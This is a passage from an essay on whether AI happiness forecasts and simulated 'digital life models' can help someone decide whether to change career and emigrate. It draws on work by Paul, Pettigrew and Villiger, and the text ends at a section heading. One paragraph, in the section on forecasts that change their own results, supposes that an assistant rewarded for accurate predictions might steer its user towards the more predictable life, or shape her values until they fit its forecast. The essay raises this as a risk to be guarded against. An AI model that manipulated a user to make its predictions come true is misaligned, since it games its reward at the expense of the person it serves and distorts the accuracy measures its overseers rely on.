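Most people didn't believe this would work. After the speed dates, 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would help them predict a future date more than another woman's report would. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) also found that other people's reports improved predictions, but had less influence when people also had information about the event. Ana has read a lot about Lisbon, so she may pay too little attention to someone who lives there.

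Gilbert accepts that another person's report is a poor guide when people's reactions vary widely, but he thinks such cases are rare. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he predicts that if two random people ranked every possible human experience, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. That may be true, but much of the agreement would come from easy comparisons, such as between a weekend in Paris and a blow to the head. Ana is comparing two decent lives that would rank close together on anyone's list.

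Ratings of whole lives vary widely. The average for Ana's income group would differ from her own rating by about 1.7 points, according to the earlier estimate from Powdthavee's data. On the same assumptions, the rating of one random stranger from that group would differ from hers by about 2.4 points, and the average of ten strangers' ratings by about 1.8. Ratings probably vary less among people who closely resemble Ana, but one stranger's rating would still be a worse guide than the group's average.

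The women on the speed dates also met the same men, whereas two teachers in Lisbon may work in very different schools. Ana can easily find people there who chose to go and then stayed, but she should also look for some who came back. They would all have to rely on memory to tell her how much they gained, whereas the women gave their reports soon after the dates. Memory seems to have misled the Tongan migrants.

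### When the forecast changes the result

Unlike a weather forecast, Ana's happiness forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because she may act on it. If it shows that people who never learn Portuguese tend to be unhappy, she may book lessons and end up happier than predicted, which would make the forecast look wrong even though it had helped her.

Her expectations could also affect her rating directly. If she expects a 7.4, she may notice the good days more, or she may be disappointed by a life that would otherwise have pleased her. Some evidence on feelings comes from apps that predict users' moods over the menstrual cycle. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had used such apps and tracked their own moods and symptoms for eight weeks. Participants interpreted their experiences in light of the predictions and sometimes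 doubted feelings that didn't match them. The study was small and had no comparison group without predictions, so it can't show how much the predictions changed anyone's mood.

Even a small effect of the forecast on Ana's later rating would distort a test of accuracy. Suppose a forecast for Lisbon is one point too high, and reading it raises her rating by 0.2 points. Her rating will then differ from the forecast by only 0.8 points, so the system will look more accurate than it is. If Ana sets out to prove a gloomy forecast wrong, the system will look less accurate.

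People may also change what they do to fit a prediction. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this by offering participants two boxes. Box A always contained one dollar. Box B contained three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. Yet 45 per cent of participants took only Box B when told about the AI's prediction, compared with 15 per cent when told that a random generator had filled the box.

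In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. No real AI made the predictions, which were always "both boxes" for some participants and always "only Box B" for the others. The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent as people adapted their choices.

The increase came mainly from people who were predicted to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they may simply have learned to take the certain dollar, which makes the result weaker evidence that people obey AI predictions. It still shows how a system can become more accurate without learning anything, because its predictions change the situation in which people choose. The stakes were a few dollars, and nobody knows how large such effects would be for a decision to emigrate.

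*Predicting and Preferring* (Sharadin, 2023) raises a problem for models meant to predict the treatment preferences of patients who can't speak for themselves. As Villiger explains it, an algorithm can become more accurate either by predicting people's existing preferences better or by changing those preferences to match its predictions. Suppose a film service recommends thrillers to someone who only moderately enjoys them. It could try another genre, or keep recommending thrillers until she comes to like them. Repeated exposure often makes people like things more, so the second strategy can work too.

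A system that makes a single forecast has little opportunity to do this, but an assistant that talks to Ana every day for three years has plenty. If its developers reward it for accurate predictions, it might learn to steer her towards Leeds, which is easier to predict because it has the narrower range. It might also praise teaching until she values it as much as predicted. In both cases it would score highly for accuracy, though she might have been happier if it had left her alone. Sharadin argues that machine learning researchers should provide assurance on this problem before experiments with patient preference models go ahead.

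### A study that could settle the question

The comparison proposed earlier, in which people and machines predict the same later ratings, would show who better predicts how a person will rate the life they chose, but not who better predicts the difference between two possible lives, because each participant would live only one of them. To test predictions of that difference, researchers need something random that changes what people do, as Levitt's coin toss did.

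Researchers could recruit people who are seriously undecided about moving or changing career, record their current life satisfaction and interview them. They would then collect the same human and machine predictions as in the earlier comparison, along with predictions based on reports from similar people who had already made the change. They would seal all the predictions before anything else happened.

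Next, the researchers could choose some participants by lottery and offer to pay for their retraining or moving costs. They would then ask everyone, including those who had moved back, about their life satisfaction after one, three and five years, because a single survey in the first year might capture only a temporary boost.

This still wouldn't reveal whether any one forecast was right. Register and colleagues compare probabilistic life forecasts to forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain, whose accuracy we judge over many days. But we can see whether it rained each day, whereas we never see whether Lisbon was better for Ana than Leeds would have been. The researchers would therefore have to compare groups. They could divide participants into halves with high and low predicted gains, then use the lottery to estimate the average effect of changing in each half. If the forecasts were useful,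 the half with high predicted gains would gain more. The researchers would then divide the same participants by their own predictions and see which method produced the larger difference in average gain between the halves.

The study would have to be large. Suppose again that the forecast captures a quarter of the variation in individual effects, so that people in the upper half gain about one point more on average than those in the lower half, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 after adjustment for where people started. Levitt's coin changed the decisions of about 11 per cent of people. With a nudge that weak, the study would need roughly 25,000 completed follow-ups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is more than the total number of tosses he collected. If the lottery changed the decisions of 40 per cent of people, about 2,000 would be enough.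 Showing that the forecast is more accurate than people's own predictions would require more follow-ups, because the two would often agree.

Most participants should not see the machine's forecast, so that it can't influence their ratings. To measure how much seeing it changes people's decisions and later satisfaction, the researchers could show it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with everyone else.

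The language model would be out of date long before the five years were over. The researchers could keep the original interviews and run newer models on them, as long as those models had never had access to the participants' later answers.

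## Can a forecast supply the value of an experience the chooser has never had?

Even if a forecast passed every test of accuracy, Ana would still face Paul's objection that she can't know what teaching in Lisbon would be worth to her until she has done it. The forecast would give her a number for her table, but philosophers disagree about whether she could rationally rely on it.

### Paul's argument

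Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument in steps before criticising it. Applied to Ana, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Moving to Lisbon to teach may give Ana an experience of a kind she has never had.
2. She can't know what such an experience is like until she has it.
3. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't rationally judge its subjective value for her.
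4. If she can't judge the subjective value of an outcome, she can't rationally choose between options when one of them may lead to it.
5. So she can't rationally choose between Lisbon and Leeds.

The conclusion applies to staying as well as going, so it gives Ana no reason to favour staying. Paul holds that someone who imagines parenthood and decides against it is no more rational than someone who imagines it and decides in favour.

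Ana might still guess a 9 and later find that the life is worth a 9 to her, but Paul would say that she was lucky. She was like someone who puts a price on a lottery prize without knowing what it is.

Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't solve the problem. Ana's table already lists liking and disliking teaching as separate outcomes, but she also needs to know how much she would like or dislike it, and Paul thinks only experience can teach her that. She also can't use the usual rules for decisions under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule works without probabilities, but Ana is missing some of the values she needs to compare the worst outcomes.

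The argument covers only choices that depend on what a life would be like for the chooser. If Ana's father fell ill in Lisbon, she would have a strong reason to move there and look after him, and she could understand that reason from Leeds. But Paul warns that what a life is like can be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, so even then Ana could not ignore what living in Lisbon would be like for her.

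### Learning the value from other people

Dougherty and colleagues accept that Ana can't know what the new life is like, but argue that this doesn't stop her from judging its value. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement, yet they can tell that it would be bad for them.

The main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and customers have an experience inside that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went in.

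People who emigrate to teach don't all agree like this. Dougherty and colleagues also consider durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and suppose that half of those who try it quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. Someone who has never eaten it should then think she has an even chance of liking it, and decide based on how much she minds the risk. Moving to Lisbon is more like trying durian than like the closet, but Ana can still reason about it in the same way.

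Ana can also learn from how people behave. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach can see that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. She could spend a day at a Lisbon school and notice whether the teachers linger in the staff room or hurry home.

Ana can also draw on her own past. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce has good reason to avoid Vegemite, which is also intensely salty and savoury. If Ana has enjoyed explaining tax rules to new colleagues, she has some evidence that she would enjoy teaching. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that people can know what something is like to a greater or lesser degree. Ana may know enough about what teaching is like to estimate its value, even if she doesn't know fully. In that case, Paul would be wrong to infer complete ignorance from partial ignorance.

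According to Dougherty and colleagues, Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that people can reasonably rely on what others tell them about the value of transformative experiences. In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Nathaniel Sharadin also uses testimony to answer Paul.

If the argument worked, it would apply to minor decisions as well as major ones. Dougherty and colleagues point out that almost any choice has some chance of leading to a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, might eventually lead to parenthood. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices, where people's reports conflict and the chooser's core preferences may change. Dougherty and colleagues agree that these choices are hard, but they attribute much of the difficulty to scarce or conflicting evidence, which also makes some decisions about familiar things hard. Better data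 and models could reduce that difficulty, which is encouraging for happiness forecasts.

### Putting other people's answers in the table

Richard Pettigrew shows how Ana could include such evidence in her calculation. Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, explains the method, which treats the unknown value as one more thing to be uncertain about. Ana divides the outcome "settled, likes teaching" into several outcomes that differ only in how much the life is worth to her. She then uses other people's reports to judge how likely each one is. Suppose she finds 100 people who moved, settled and liked teaching:

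| Value they report | Number of people | Share × value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.2 |

The products add up to 8.0, so Ana replaces her 9 with an 8. Lisbon's total in her original table falls from 6.8 to 6.3, still just above the 6.2 for Leeds. A happiness forecast could use the same calculation with more people and give more weight to those who resemble her.

Villiger discusses a technical objection to this method from Yoaav Isaacs. In expected utility theory, a person's numbers show only how that person's outcomes compare with each other, so Ana can't use another person's 8 until she converts it to her own scale. Converting between two scales requires two fixed points, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

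Suppose Marta, who teaches in Lisbon, values her life there at 8. She would give 2 to a year of unemployment and 9 to a year of paid travel, while Ana would give them 4 and 8. If each of those years is really worth the same to both women, Marta's 8 converts to about 7.4 for Ana:

$$4 + (8-2) \times \frac{8-4}{9-2} \approx 7.4$$

But nobody can check whether the two years are worth the same to both of them, and Villiger notes that ordinary statistics contain no such fixed points.

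Surveys use a looser method, in which everyone answers on a scale with the same labels. In his 2026 paper, Villiger objects that the steps on such a scale may not be equal, that people may understand the labels differently, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. These are good reasons to treat the ratings as rough, but not as useless. In the surveys that Oparina and colleagues analysed, facts about people's lives predicted a good part of the variation in their ratings, which would be surprising if everyone used the scale completely differently. Since Paul would accept a rough value, the disagreement is about whether other people's ratings can provide one.

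### Choosing without the missing value

Perhaps Ana can rank her options without knowing what teaching in Lisbon would be like. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli defend this idea with an example described in Villiger's *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023). A woman deciding whether to have a child gives 40 per cent of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood would be like for her. Her partner wants a child, and the options are equal on money. On those two factors, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the remaining 0.25 all went to not having a child, that option would reach only 0.425, so she can rank the options without knowing what parenthood would be like.

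Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would weigh such a decision. On average, participants gave subjective value only 17 per cent of the weight, and they estimated that it would affect the decision in about 35 per cent of cases. But a later study by Chituc and colleagues suggests that people give subjective value little weight partly because they find it hard to judge.

Villiger also objects that the example works only because no consideration can score below 0 or above 1. If a new life could be miserable enough to outweigh both a partner's wishes and a sound income, limiting the weight of how it feels to 25 per cent would hide that danger. Ana should be equally suspicious of any app that gives "how it will feel" a fixed share of a total score.

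In his 2021 paper, Villiger uses a different method, which requires only a rough idea of how good or bad an outcome could be. Sometimes this is easy, since nobody needs to be eaten by a shark to know that every version of it is bad. When a person has no specific evidence, Villiger relies on the general claims that experiences can't become endlessly better or worse, and that the worst ones are further below neutral than the best ones are above it.

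Suppose neutral is 0, the worst possible life in Lisbon is −10 and the best is +6. If Ana treats every value in between as equally likely, the average is −2. She should then stay in Leeds if her life there is neutral or better. If her life there is close to unbearable, at −9, she should go, because she has much more to gain than to lose. Villiger applies this reasoning to trans people for whom life without transition is barely endurable.

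The method is less convincing for someone in Ana's position. A contented person who followed it would turn down almost any major new experience if she knew only that it might turn out well or badly. Ana can learn more than that by reading about teachers in Lisbon and talking to some of them. Once she has that evidence, she has no reason to treat misery and mild contentment as equally likely.

Villiger's 2023 account does use such evidence. It allows Ana to choose a life she wants if three conditions hold:

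- When she has wanted a transformative outcome before and got it, living through it has usually been good for her.
- People who wanted to move and teach, and then did so, generally report that living that life is good.
- The other benefits of Lisbon, leaving aside what living there is like, are worth at least as much as her whole life in Leeds.

If the first two conditions hold, Ana can expect living in Lisbon to add some value, although she doesn't know how much. If the third also holds, she can expect Lisbon to be the better choice. A forecast could help with the second condition, which would be easier than predicting a score because it would only need to show whether the experience is likely to be good or bad.

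Ana's reason for changing careers also matters on this account. Villiger cites Orna Donath's interviews with 23 mothers who regretted having children. Of the 13 whose decisions Donath describes, 11 had not wanted a child for its own sake or had not thought the decision through. Some had given in to a husband who threatened divorce. These interviews can't show how common such regret is, but they suggest it would help Ana to ask whether she wants to teach or only wants to leave her desk, and to look for reports from people who changed careers for the same reason.

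The third condition is hard for someone with a decent life to meet. If Ana's life in Leeds is worth 6 altogether, Lisbon must be worth at least 6 without counting the pleasure of living there. It probably isn't worth that much, since she would take a pay cut and lose her pension. In that case she couldn't use this method to justify going, but it wouldn't follow that she should stay.

### Irrational or only inauthentic?

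Paul's main reply to Pettigrew concerns the kind of evidence he uses. If ten of the 100 people in Ana's table had reported a 6 instead of a 9, the average would fall from 8.0 to 7.7, Lisbon's total would fall to 6.15, and Ana should stay in Leeds. Her hopes, her character and her understanding of teaching would not have changed. Paul would say that Ana is alienated from a decision made in this way. Villiger uses Paul's term "epistemic alienation" for a chooser's disconnection from the values that guide her choice when those values come from other people.

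Paul's example is Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but decides to have one because she learns that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues disagree. They think Anne had a belief about what would be good for her, met strong evidence against it and changed her mind. The evidence came from other parents, but it was about whether Anne's own preferences would be satisfied.

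On rationality, Dougherty and colleagues have the better argument. If ten more trainee teachers had dropped out of a course, Ana would also change her table, though nothing about her had changed, and nobody would find that odd. Paul seems to accept much of this. According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's survey of the debate, she acknowledges that relying on other people's reports can sometimes lead to a "rational" choice, but one that sacrifices authenticity, which she generally finds unacceptable. She considers a choice authentic only if the chooser imagines the outcome from her own perspective and values it on that basis. So even if Ana somehow knew the correct value without imagining the life, a choice based on it would not be authentic.

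Dougherty and colleagues reply that "first-personal" can mean two things. Ana might decide by imagining the new life from the inside, or she might decide with the aim of satisfying her own preferences. They think authenticity plausibly requires that aim but see no reason it should require imagining the life. Ana still has the aim if she relies on other teachers' reports because she wants a life she herself will value.

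This answers the charge that Ana has let strangers' preferences decide for her, but it doesn't remove the gap in her understanding. She could have good evidence that her life in Lisbon would be worth an 8 to her and still have no idea why.

*Transformative Experience* reports that Paul makes an exception for "reflective replacement", in which scientific evidence takes the place of imagination when it shows very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be. For example, someone who has never taken heroin can rationally and authentically refuse it because the evidence of long-term harm is so clear. The objection to statistics, including AI forecasts, therefore weakens as they become more accurate. Ana's forecast is nowhere near that standard, since its likely range for Lisbon includes the whole range for Leeds.

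### How a digital life model would work

Register and colleagues propose the digital life model partly to reduce this gap in understanding. For Ana's decision, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Simulate Ana.** Developers train an AI model on information about her, which might include interviews, messages and past decisions, so that it responds as she would and reflects her values and personality.
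2. **Model her circumstances.** A second model combines general knowledge, such as how schools work and how people's values tend to change after emigrating, with facts about Ana's savings, her Portuguese and the jobs open to her.
3. **Run the two together.** The simulated Ana starts teaching and meets a difficult class. This changes her confidence and perhaps her values, which affects what she does next, which in turn changes her circumstances.
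4. **Repeat with different luck.** The program varies the events, produces hundreds of life paths for each option, and groups similar ones together.

Governments already use software that does something similar to the last two steps. Statistics Canada's LifePaths simulates the education, work, marriages and health of many invented people to help predict the effects of policies. A digital life model would instead simulate many possible futures for one real person.

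For the first step, Register and colleagues cite early evidence that AI can capture some of what an individual is like. In one study, language models trained on 60 pieces of conversational data predicted people's survey answers with 80 per cent accuracy. In another, models judged personality from short written accounts or video diaries, and their scores matched people's self-ratings about as closely as other people's judgements usually do. Both studies concern people as they are now, but the third step requires predicting how Ana would change.

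Each typical future would come with an explanation of how it relates to what Ana values today. Its story, told as if by the Ana who lived it, could draw on her past. For example, it might compare the end of a school term with the week before a tax deadline. Register and colleagues hope such comparisons would help her imagine a life she can't yet picture on her own.

They concede that reading the story would not give Ana the experience, and that even rich descriptions may not capture what a life is like. A choice made with this help would not be perfectly authentic in Paul's sense, but they think it could be more authentic than one that relies on statistics or imagination alone.

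A remark in Paul's 2015 paper suggests that she would be harder to satisfy. She thinks that even if someone's perfect duplicate had a child and described the experience to them, they probably still wouldn't know what it is like. A simulated Ana falls well short of a perfect duplicate and has never taught a class. Villiger similarly doubts that chatting with a digital twin would help more than talking to a real person who was once similar to the chooser and has since had the experience.

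The stories could also mislead Ana. Register and colleagues warn that fluent writing may make biased or mistaken information more persuasive. If the story in which she is happy is more vivid than the one in which she is lonely, she may choose that future because its story is better written.

Running the model hundreds of times would not correct its mistakes either. Suppose the simulated Ana settles happily in 300 of 500 runs. That is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which more runs would narrow. But the margin covers only chance variation between runs. If the model exaggerates how much people enjoy teaching, every run will share that error, and developers could find it only by comparing the model's predictions with real lives.

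Register and colleagues also acknowledge that small events can send a life in a very different direction, that a model might miss a developing illness or a religious conversion, and that people may deliberately change how they respond to events. Register and colleagues expect moves and career changes to be easier to model than relationships, because a relationship depends on the choices of two people. The model also wouldn't need to simulate everyone Ana might meet, only the few people who matter most to the decision. Both points make Ana's choice one of the better candidates for such a model.

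### Villiger's dilemma

Villiger doubts that personal data can ever give a forecast the right kind of value. He argues this by examining models that predict the treatment preferences of patients who can't speak for themselves. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use large surveys to find which treatments people of similar age and background to the patient prefer. Critics objected that such a prediction does not respect the patient as an individual, because it leaves out her own reasons.

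Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised patient preference predictor, which they first proposed in 2024. Developers would adapt a language model to one patient using material by or about her. The model would then estimate what she would choose if she were able to decide. Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that healthy people could use the system to draft instructions for their future care, then correct and approve the draft while they still can.

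Ben Schwan, quoted by Villiger, goes further and suggests that such a system might help to justify overruling a competent patient whose decision clearly conflicted with her deeper commitments. A system that could identify a person's values that well might also seem able to show Ana what teaching in Lisbon would be worth to her.

Villiger argues that it couldn't, because even a personalised forecast depends on a general rule. He considers where the rule could come from:

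- **Other people's lives.** A rule that people who write warmly about children gain more from teaching is about the right outcome, but the values behind it belong to other people.
- **Ana's own life.** The system might find that whenever Ana has written warmly about an option, she has later been glad she chose it. The values are hers, but none of them concern teaching in Lisbon, because she has never done it.

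Villiger concludes that, either way, the forecast doesn't contain Ana's own value for the new life. He also asks what she should do if the two rules lead to different choices.

A predictor for an unconscious patient is meant to recover preferences the patient held while still able to decide. Researchers can test it by asking healthy people what they would want and comparing their answers with its predictions, as Earp and colleagues describe. But asking Ana what she wants today would not test a forecast of how she would value a life she hasn't yet experienced.

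Despite the dilemma, a forecast can use other teachers' lives as evidence of what Ana herself would value. A doctor can similarly combine a patient's blood tests with other patients' results to predict how that patient will respond to a drug she has never taken. Although some of the evidence comes from other people, the prediction is about her own response.

Villiger's 2023 account combines the two kinds of rule. Ana would first check whether her past desires have been reliable, then whether similar desires worked out for other people who made the same move. He presents this as a way to choose both rationally and authentically. In his 2026 paper, he gives no clear reason why an AI system couldn't help her with both checks.

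### Would accuracy be enough?

Villiger anticipates the reply that only accuracy matters. He assumes that a system predicts Ana's values correctly, then turns to the problem that her values may change. This leaves the reply largely unanswered with respect to her missing value. If a system had correctly predicted how thousands of people would value lives that were new to them, Ana would have good reason to use its number, wherever it came from.

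Accuracy would also help to settle what she should do when the two rules disagree. Suppose a forecast from other people's lives gives Lisbon a 6.5, with a typical error of 1.5 points, and one from Ana's past gives it an 8, with a typical error of 2. If the errors are unrelated, and neither forecast tends to be too high or too low, the best combination gives more weight to the more accurate one:

$$\frac{6.5/1.5^2 + 8/2^2}{1/1.5^2 + 1/2^2} \approx 7.0$$

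Ana has made too few choices of this size to work out on her own how far off a forecast based on her past would typically be. Researchers would have to check how well other people's personal patterns predicted their experiences after a major change. Villiger is right that every forecast relies on information about other people's lives at some point, but that alone doesn't make a forecast inaccurate.

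His complaint that a prediction doesn't explain why Ana would value the new life is harder to dismiss, and it matters in practice. Suppose a system predicts an 8 because people like her gained most from shorter working days. If her school in Lisbon expects her to stay until seven every evening, that reason no longer applies, but she can't correct the forecast unless she knows the reason. Even a system with an excellent record could fail her like this if her circumstances differed from those of the people in its training data. Understanding the reasons would therefore help her judge the number, apart from any worry about authenticity.

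No existing system has the record this thought experiment assumes, and the ratings such systems predict are only a substitute for subjective value. Ana can reasonably treat a forecast as further evidence about the missing entry and lower her 9 a little if the forecast is lower. Copying the forecast straight into the table would be justified only if the system were much more accurate than any has been shown to be.

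Even then, the number would describe how Ana would value her life after several years of teaching, when she might care about different things.

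## If the choice changes what you value, whose happiness should count?

Suppose a system with an excellent record correctly predicts that Ana would rate her life at 10 after three years in a cult. Register and colleagues use joining a cult as an example of a choice where even a correct forecast may give a person no reason to go ahead. Ana would be content only because she had come to share the cult's values. She might put obedience to its leader above her friends and her independence, and today she doesn't want to become someone who is happy with that.

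The same problem arises even without the manipulation that cults use. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who wants to give away his wealth but expects to become more conservative as he ages. If he keeps the money, his older self will be glad, so a forecast of his happiness at 60 might well favour keeping it. The young man would consider that forecast irrelevant.

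In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a case closer to Ana's. Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. The conservation job suits her present values, while police work would frustrate her because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs. If Aneri joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Pettigrew raises the same question about emigrating, asking whether he should decide by his current values or by those he would have in the other country.

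Paul argues that choosing a future because it will suit your changed values can alienate your present self from your later one. Villiger uses Paul's term "metaphysical alienation" for this, to distinguish it from relying on other people's values. If Ana doesn't share her later self's values, it is unclear why she should work towards a life that only her later self would appreciate.

This can't rule out every change of values. At 34, Ana may care about things that would have bored her at 20, and few people would say she has betrayed her younger self. People can also want their values to change. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who might influence him. Similarly, Ana might hope teaching would make her care less about money.

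### Does an 8 still mean the same thing?

Even if both selves should count, their scores may not be comparable. Suppose Ana rates her life an 8 after a good year in Leeds and an 8 again after three years in Lisbon. She may be equally satisfied by the same standards, or she may be judging her life by different things, such as her pupils' progress instead of her chances of promotion. Or she may have changed what she means by an 8.

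Economists and psychologists call the last possibility scale norming. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) defines it as using a qualitatively different scale to answer the same question in different years. A person who would say her life is improving might then give the same score every year. Fabian distinguishes this from adaptation. If Ana adapts to Lisbon, the city pleases her less than it did at first. If she norms her scale, the city may please her as much as ever, but she now needs more to call her life an 8.

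Isaacs's objection to borrowing Marta's score also applies here. Pettigrew notes that some philosophers see the same difficulty in comparing different selves of one person. To convert the later Ana's scores to her own scale, the present Ana would need two experiences that are worth the same to both of them, perhaps a week with a broken leg and a week's holiday with an old friend. But she can't be sure that a move that changes her values wouldn't also change how much those experiences are worth to her.

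Fabian reports substantial evidence that scale norming happens. The Tongan migrants' memories of home also suggest that standards can shift after a move.

However, *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025) reports on 4,999 people who completed the same questionnaire twice, six years apart, rating five statements about their lives for a total score from 5 to 35. The average was 27.0 both times, and the correlation between people's two scores was 0.66. The questionnaire also passed a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether answers to the separate statements reflect overall satisfaction in the same way on both occasions. People whose scores rose tended to have become less anxious (a correlation of −0.30) and to have better mental health (0.26), so the changes in score were not just changes in how people used the numbers.

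This makes it reasonable to compare most people's scores across years. It gives weaker support for comparing Ana's scores before and after a transformative choice, because few people in a general sample are likely to have changed both country and occupation. An invariance test can also miss a change in standards that affects all the statements equally, because such a change looks the same as a change in satisfaction.

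Researchers could check whether Ana's use of the scale changes by asking her to rate several short descriptions of other people's lives today and to rate them again in three years. If she gave the same lives much lower scores the second time, her 8 would no longer mean what it used to. The researchers still couldn't tell whether her values had changed or only how she used the numbers.

### Giving each self a share of the decision

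If the scores can be compared after all, Ana could follow Pettigrew's proposal and treat herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, then decide on behalf of the whole group.

The group doesn't need to average its beliefs. All of Ana's selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if she uses her present probabilities, updated with the best evidence she has. But they don't all want the same things from life. A later self could reasonably complain if the present Ana used only her own values, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of what each self values. Slightly simplified, his rule is:

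$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, U_i(a, s)$$

Here *a* is an option and *s* is one way things might turn out, including how Ana's values would develop. *P* is the probability she now gives to *s* if she takes that option. *U*ᵢ is how much the self at time *i* values the result, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and past selves can have weight too. Apart from the weights, this is an ordinary expected value calculation.

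To see what the weights do, suppose Ana knows exactly how both options would turn out and has only two selves to consider. Staying in Leeds is worth 7 to the present Ana and 7 to the Ana who has stayed. Moving to Lisbon is worth 5 to the present Ana, who cares about her salary and her career, but 8 to the Ana who has moved. If the present Ana's weight is *w*, the value of moving is:

$$5w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 3w$$

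| Present Ana's weight | Value of moving | Value of staying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7 | Leeds |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7 | Leeds |
| 1/3 | 7.0 | 7 | Tie |
| 1/5 | 7.4 | 7 | Lisbon |
| 0 | 8.0 | 7 | Lisbon |

Moving wins only if the present Ana's weight is below one third. If the two selves had an equal say, she should stay.

This threshold depends on the forecast. If the later Ana would value the move at 9 instead of 8, moving scores higher whenever the present Ana's weight is below 50 per cent. If she would value it at 7.5, the weight has to be below 20 per cent. The threshold also depends on how the later Ana's scale converts to the present Ana's. If the later Ana's 8 were worth only 7.2 on the present Ana's scale, the weight would have to be below about 9 per cent.

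But no forecast can tell Ana what the weight should be. Villiger points out that this is a question about what she ought to do, and that it would remain even if an AI system predicted her future values and satisfaction perfectly. Researchers could survey how much weight people give to their later selves, but most people might be giving too much or too little. They could also find out which weights lead to choices that people are later glad they made, but that would judge the weights by the later self's opinion, and how much that opinion should count is what's in dispute. A chatbot could discuss the arguments with Ana, but it couldn't find the answer in data about movers.

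Ana can't avoid the question by giving every year of her life the same weight, because that is also a judgement about what matters. If she expects to live another 50 years and her values would change after two, the present Ana's weight is 4 per cent and Lisbon wins easily. But the same rule could also lead her to join the cult. Suppose joining is worth 1 to the present Ana and 10 to the Ana who has joined, while staying out is worth 7 to both. Joining then wins if the present Ana's weight is below one third, which is also the threshold for moving to Lisbon, so any fixed weight that favours Lisbon also favours the cult.

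Pettigrew's rule allows two replies. First, utilities, unlike survey answers, don't have to stop at 1. If joining the cult is worth −20 to the present Ana, joining comes out ahead only if her weight is below one tenth. Second, the weights can differ between possible futures, so the Ana in the cult could get less weight than the Ana in Lisbon. But someone would have to decide why she deserves less, and the scores alone don't provide a reason.

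Another difficulty, as Pettigrew shows, is that his rule can favour one option when Ana describes the outcomes broadly and the other when she divides them further. He recommends describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves would care about. Ana might not mind now whether she teaches in a wealthy district or a poor one, but in a few years she might care a great deal. A forecast that covered only "teaching in Lisbon" would leave out the district.

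### Letting one self decide

A simpler answer is to count only Ana's present values. The present Ana has to make the decision, and under this rule she stays out of the cult and the nobleman can give away his money. The rule works badly when a later self has to live with the result. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him, for £50 now, a trip at age 90 to a theme park full of frightening rides. Erik loves such rides today but probably won't at 90. If he considers only what he enjoys now, he should buy the trip. He can avoid this by caring now about what his older self will enjoy, but then his decision depends on his older self's preferences again.

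The present Ana may also lack settled values. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) describes research in which people who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading saw it more positively than people who were first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. The paper concludes that people often construct their preferences on the spot. Ana's answer about Lisbon might similarly depend on whether a chatbot first asks how much salary she would give up to teach, or how much extra she would want before leaving Leeds. Preferences about a career may be firmer than preferences about a poetry reading, but she could ask herself both questions and see whether her answer changes.

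Alternatively, the later Ana could be the judge, since she will know what the new life is like. People reason this way when they say they'll be glad they did it. In a paper about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, Pettigrew discusses an objection from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed them. Similarly, if an AI system talked Ana into moving, her later gratitude wouldn't prove that the advice was good, since the cult's members may be grateful too.

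Pettigrew's book describes a harder case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, a child conceived then won't have this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for the healthy child she could have had. She can therefore predict that she would be glad of either choice, but that prediction is no evidence that conceiving now is a good idea.

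Sometimes people can't settle a choice by asking what their later selves would prefer, because whichever option they take, they will later prefer the other. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and she will find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will know the book would have met them and wish she had written it.

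### Changes that the present self can endorse

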